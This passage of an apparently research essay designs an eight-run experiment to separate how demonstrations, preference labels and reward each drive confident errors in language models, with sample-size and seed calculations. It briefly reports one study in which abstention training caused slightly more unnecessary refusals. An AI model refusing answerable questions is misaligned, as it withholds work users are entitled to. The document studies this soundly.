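| 2 | Abstentions added | Original | Accuracy-only |
| 3 | Original | Balanced | Accuracy-only |
| 4 | Original | Original | Abstention credit |
| 5 | Abstentions added | Balanced | Accuracy-only |
| 6 | Abstentions added | Original | Abstention credit |
| 7 | Original | Balanced | Abstention credit |
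| 8 | Abstentions added | Balanced | Abstention credit |

Each change appears in four runs and is absent from four otherwise identical ones, so all eight runs help to estimate its effect. The prompts, the number of training steps and the order of the data should stay the same. Luo and colleagues also held the data order fixed. All the runs share a base model, so they cannot test the pretraining explanation.

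Olmo 3's published labels cannot test the rater explanation directly either, because no human raters compared the answers. To study human raters, the experiment would need new labels from people who compare answers without a reference answer, much as raters do in practice. These would serve as the original labels, and rewriting the pairs would produce the balanced version. Keeping Olmo 3's own labels would show the effect of those labels but not what people prefer.

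A ninth run would measure the effect of optimization alone. It would keep the original demonstrations and reward but choose the preferred answer in each pair at random. If confident errors rise as much in this run as in run 1, raters' preference for confidence is not needed to explain the increase.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) used shuffled labels in this way, as a control for a method of training on moral judgments. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trained models on human-written responses, giving more weight to those people preferred, and made forty control versions that randomly reassigned the weights among responses to the same prompt. All forty controls predicted human writing worse than models trained with equal weights. Weighting by real preferences harmed prediction no more than random weighting did, which suggests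 that unequal weighting was enough to cause the harm.

However, shuffled labels probably understate how much DPO sharpens probabilities. Random labels push the model in conflicting directions and much of their effect cancels out, whereas consistent labels let DPO keep widening the gap between preferred and rejected answers. A tenth run could use a consistent but irrelevant rule, such as preferring British spelling, on pairs of answers that sound equally confident. Any rise in confident errors would then come from learning a consistent preference, whatever its content.

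### Measuring the results

The models should answer familiar, unfamiliar and unanswerable questions, none of which appear in the fine-tuning data. Sorting familiar from unfamiliar questions by the base model's performance, as Gekhman and colleagues did, keeps the groups the same in every run. Researchers should report results for unfamiliar and unanswerable questions separately, since they test different skills.

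Researchers can estimate the probability of an answer by grouping sampled answers by meaning, as *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* does, so that variations in wording don't lower the estimate. Repeated sampling also shows how consistently a model repeats an error. For 68% of the confident errors Huang and colleagues found in tuned models, the models kept giving the same false answer when sampled again.

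The experiments should measure stated confidence both by asking for a number and by counting hedges in ordinary, free-form replies. For models that reason first, they should measure confidence separately before and after reasoning, since Li and colleagues found that training can improve one and damage the other. Testing every run after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR would also provide the comparison of stated confidence across stages that *Wired for Overconfidence* proposes as a next step.

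When a model can abstain, a fall in errors is an improvement only if the model still answers familiar questions, so researchers should report how often it abstains on each kind of question.

### Why the causes have no fixed shares

Suppose the experiment gave the following rates of confident errors. The numbers are invented, and the preference labels stay the same throughout.

| | Accuracy-only reward | Abstention credit |
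|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 30% | 18% |
| Abstentions added | 24% | 6% |

Changing the demonstrations alone lowers the rate by 6 percentage points, and changing the reward alone lowers it by 12. If the effects simply added up, making both changes would lower it by 18 points, to 12%. The actual rate is 6%, so the combination removes 6 more points than expected. This extra effect is the interaction:

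interaction = (6 − 18) − (24 − 30) = −6 points

Such a result would be plausible, because the new demonstrations would supply abstentions for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

The two changes together remove 24 points. Counting the demonstrations first credits them with 6 of these points, or 25%. Counting the reward first credits the demonstrations with the remaining drop from 18% to 6%, which is 12 points, or 50%. Neither order is more correct, and averaging the two shares to get 37.5% is only a convention for dividing credit.

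The same problem arises for raters. Suppose training with an accuracy-only reward removes nearly all hedging, regardless of what the assistant learned from preference tuning. Balancing the preference labels would then make almost no difference to the finished model. If the reward instead gave credit for abstaining, the same change in labels might make a large difference. The share of overconfidence due to raters would then be close to zero in one pipeline and substantial in the other, even though the raters had made the same choices. The eight runs would give four estimates of the labels' effect, one for each combination of demonstrations and reward.

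Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. If the last cell in the invented table were 12%, the effects would add up exactly in percentage points, so there would be no interaction on that scale. But in relative terms, the demonstrations cut errors by a fifth and the reward cut them by two fifths. Combining these cuts would give 14.4% rather than 12%, so there would be an interaction on the relative scale.

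Jha and colleagues' results on medical exam questions suggest that real interactions can be large. They gave their Granite model the same reinforcement learning after different kinds of SFT. The table shows how often it abstained.

| SFT before reinforcement learning | Abstention credit of −0.5 | Abstention credit of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0% | 78% |
| "I don't know" for a random 30% of answers | 3% | 73% |
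| "I don't know" where the base model was wrong | 4% | 7% |

Raising the credit increased abstention by 78 points without the added SFT, but by only 3 points after SFT that targeted the model's own errors. On mathematics, however, abstention after the targeted SFT rose from 44% at a credit of −0.5 to 96% at a credit of 0. The tests were small, and the differences may partly reflect chance in training. Still, the reward's effect after one kind of SFT is evidently a poor guide to its effect after another.

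*Abstain-R1* (2026) also tests part of this design by comparing versions of a model trained without SFT, without reinforcement learning, and with both. Compared with SFT alone, the full training improved calibration and accuracy on answerable questions but led to slightly more unnecessary refusals. Neither study varied the preference labels.

### How many questions and how many runs

Confident errors can be rare enough that small differences matter. In Huang and colleagues' tests of Tulu 3, the rate rose from 2.8% after DPO to 3.8% after RLVR. An experiment should therefore be able to tell 4% from 3%. The usual formula for the number of questions per model is

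n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. For 4% and 3%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0291) / 0.0001 ≈ 5,300

With 500 questions per model, the expected counts would be only 20 errors against 15, a difference that could easily be chance.

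The formula assumes that each model answers its own random set of questions. If both answer the same ones, researchers can compare them question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) does in its sample-size formula. Suppose both models make a confident error on 2% of questions, only the first does on another 2%, and only the second does on 1%. The rates are still 4% and 3%, but about 2,350 questions are now enough. To detect a one-point difference within each group, researchers need a separate sample of this kind for familiar, unfamiliar and unanswerable questions.

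Adding test questions cannot make up for too few training runs. Two models trained on identical data can behave differently if they use different seeds, the numbers that control random choices such as the order of the examples. With a very large test but only one run of each kind, researchers could be certain that two models differ without knowing whether the intervention was responsible.

Variation between random seeds can be larger than the effects researchers want to study. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, found that changing the seed mattered more than any change it tested to the data or training recipe. It estimates that detecting its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points about 40. Some behaviors hardly varied between seeds, but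 the share of replies without an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%.

In the eight-run design, the number of seeds needed depends on whether the aim is to estimate an average effect or an interaction. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and each of the eight combinations has r seeds, then

standard error of an average effect = s / √(2r)

standard error of an interaction between two changes = 2s / √(2r)

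An interaction needs four times as many runs as an average effect of the same size. With three seeds per combination and a standard deviation of one percentage point, the experiment would have 80% power to detect an average effect of about 1.1 points or an interaction of about 2.3. With a standard deviation of five points, it could reliably detect only average effects of nearly 6 points or more. A few pilot runs with different seeds would show which standard deviation is closer before researchers run the rest.

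These calculations assume that researchers train every run separately from the base model, which takes 24 training jobs per seed. If runs shared stages, two SFT models could lead to four DPO models and eight RLVR models, for a total of 14 jobs. But a lucky or unlucky SFT run would then affect four finished models, and the estimated effect of the demonstrations would depend on only two SFT models per seed.

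### What would remain unsettled

Later training can hide the effects of earlier training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Tulu 3's abstention mostly improved during SFT and DPO, then got worse after RLVR. Someone who tested only the final model would have missed much of the improvement. Conversely, a change in preference labels may seem to have no effect because DPO cannot undo a habit learned in SFT. In experiments with political survey questions, Liu and colleagues found that a second round of SFT on balanced data could remove a political leaning, but DPO on balanced data left it almost intact.

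Models that behave alike can also respond differently to later changes if their training histories differ. Among Liu and colleagues' models that ended up leaning Republican, one intervention flipped 10% of the answers if the model had been neutral after its first training stage, but only 2% if it had leaned Republican from the start. Similarly, two of the eight runs could finish with the same rate of confident errors but respond differently to further training or to pressure from a user.

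Small models may not represent large ones, because the same demonstrations contain fewer answers that are unfamiliar to a large model. A large model may also be better at identifying questions it can't answer correctly, which could make abstention credit more effective. Using a bigger model to repeat run 1 and the runs that had the largest effects would show whether the effects shrink or grow with size. Even then, a commercial assistant may go through several rounds of training on data from its own earlier versions, which the eight runs do not reproduce.

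The experiment also leaves out the choice of which model to release. Researchers could rank the finished models by accuracy, rank them again with a penalty for errors, and compare how often the top model in each ranking makes confident errors. This would show how much a leaderboard could influence a release, but not how much leaderboards have influenced actual releases. Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to compete on different public leaderboards, so to measure that influence they would need a natural experiment, in which outside events produce a similar comparison.

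A good natural experiment would start with a prominent leaderboard that begins to penalize errors on a known date, for reasons unrelated to any developer's plans. Some developers would have to care about that leaderboard and others not, so that researchers could subtract industry-wide changes. Researchers would also need scores for the candidate models that companies rejected, since they can't tell from released models alone whether a company changed how it trained models or how it chose which to release. The most informative candidates would be those that had finished training before the scoring changed but were still awaiting a release decision, because the new scoring could affect only the choice among them.

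Artificial Analysis's decision to add AA-Omniscience to its index provides a date, but not the scores of rejected candidates.
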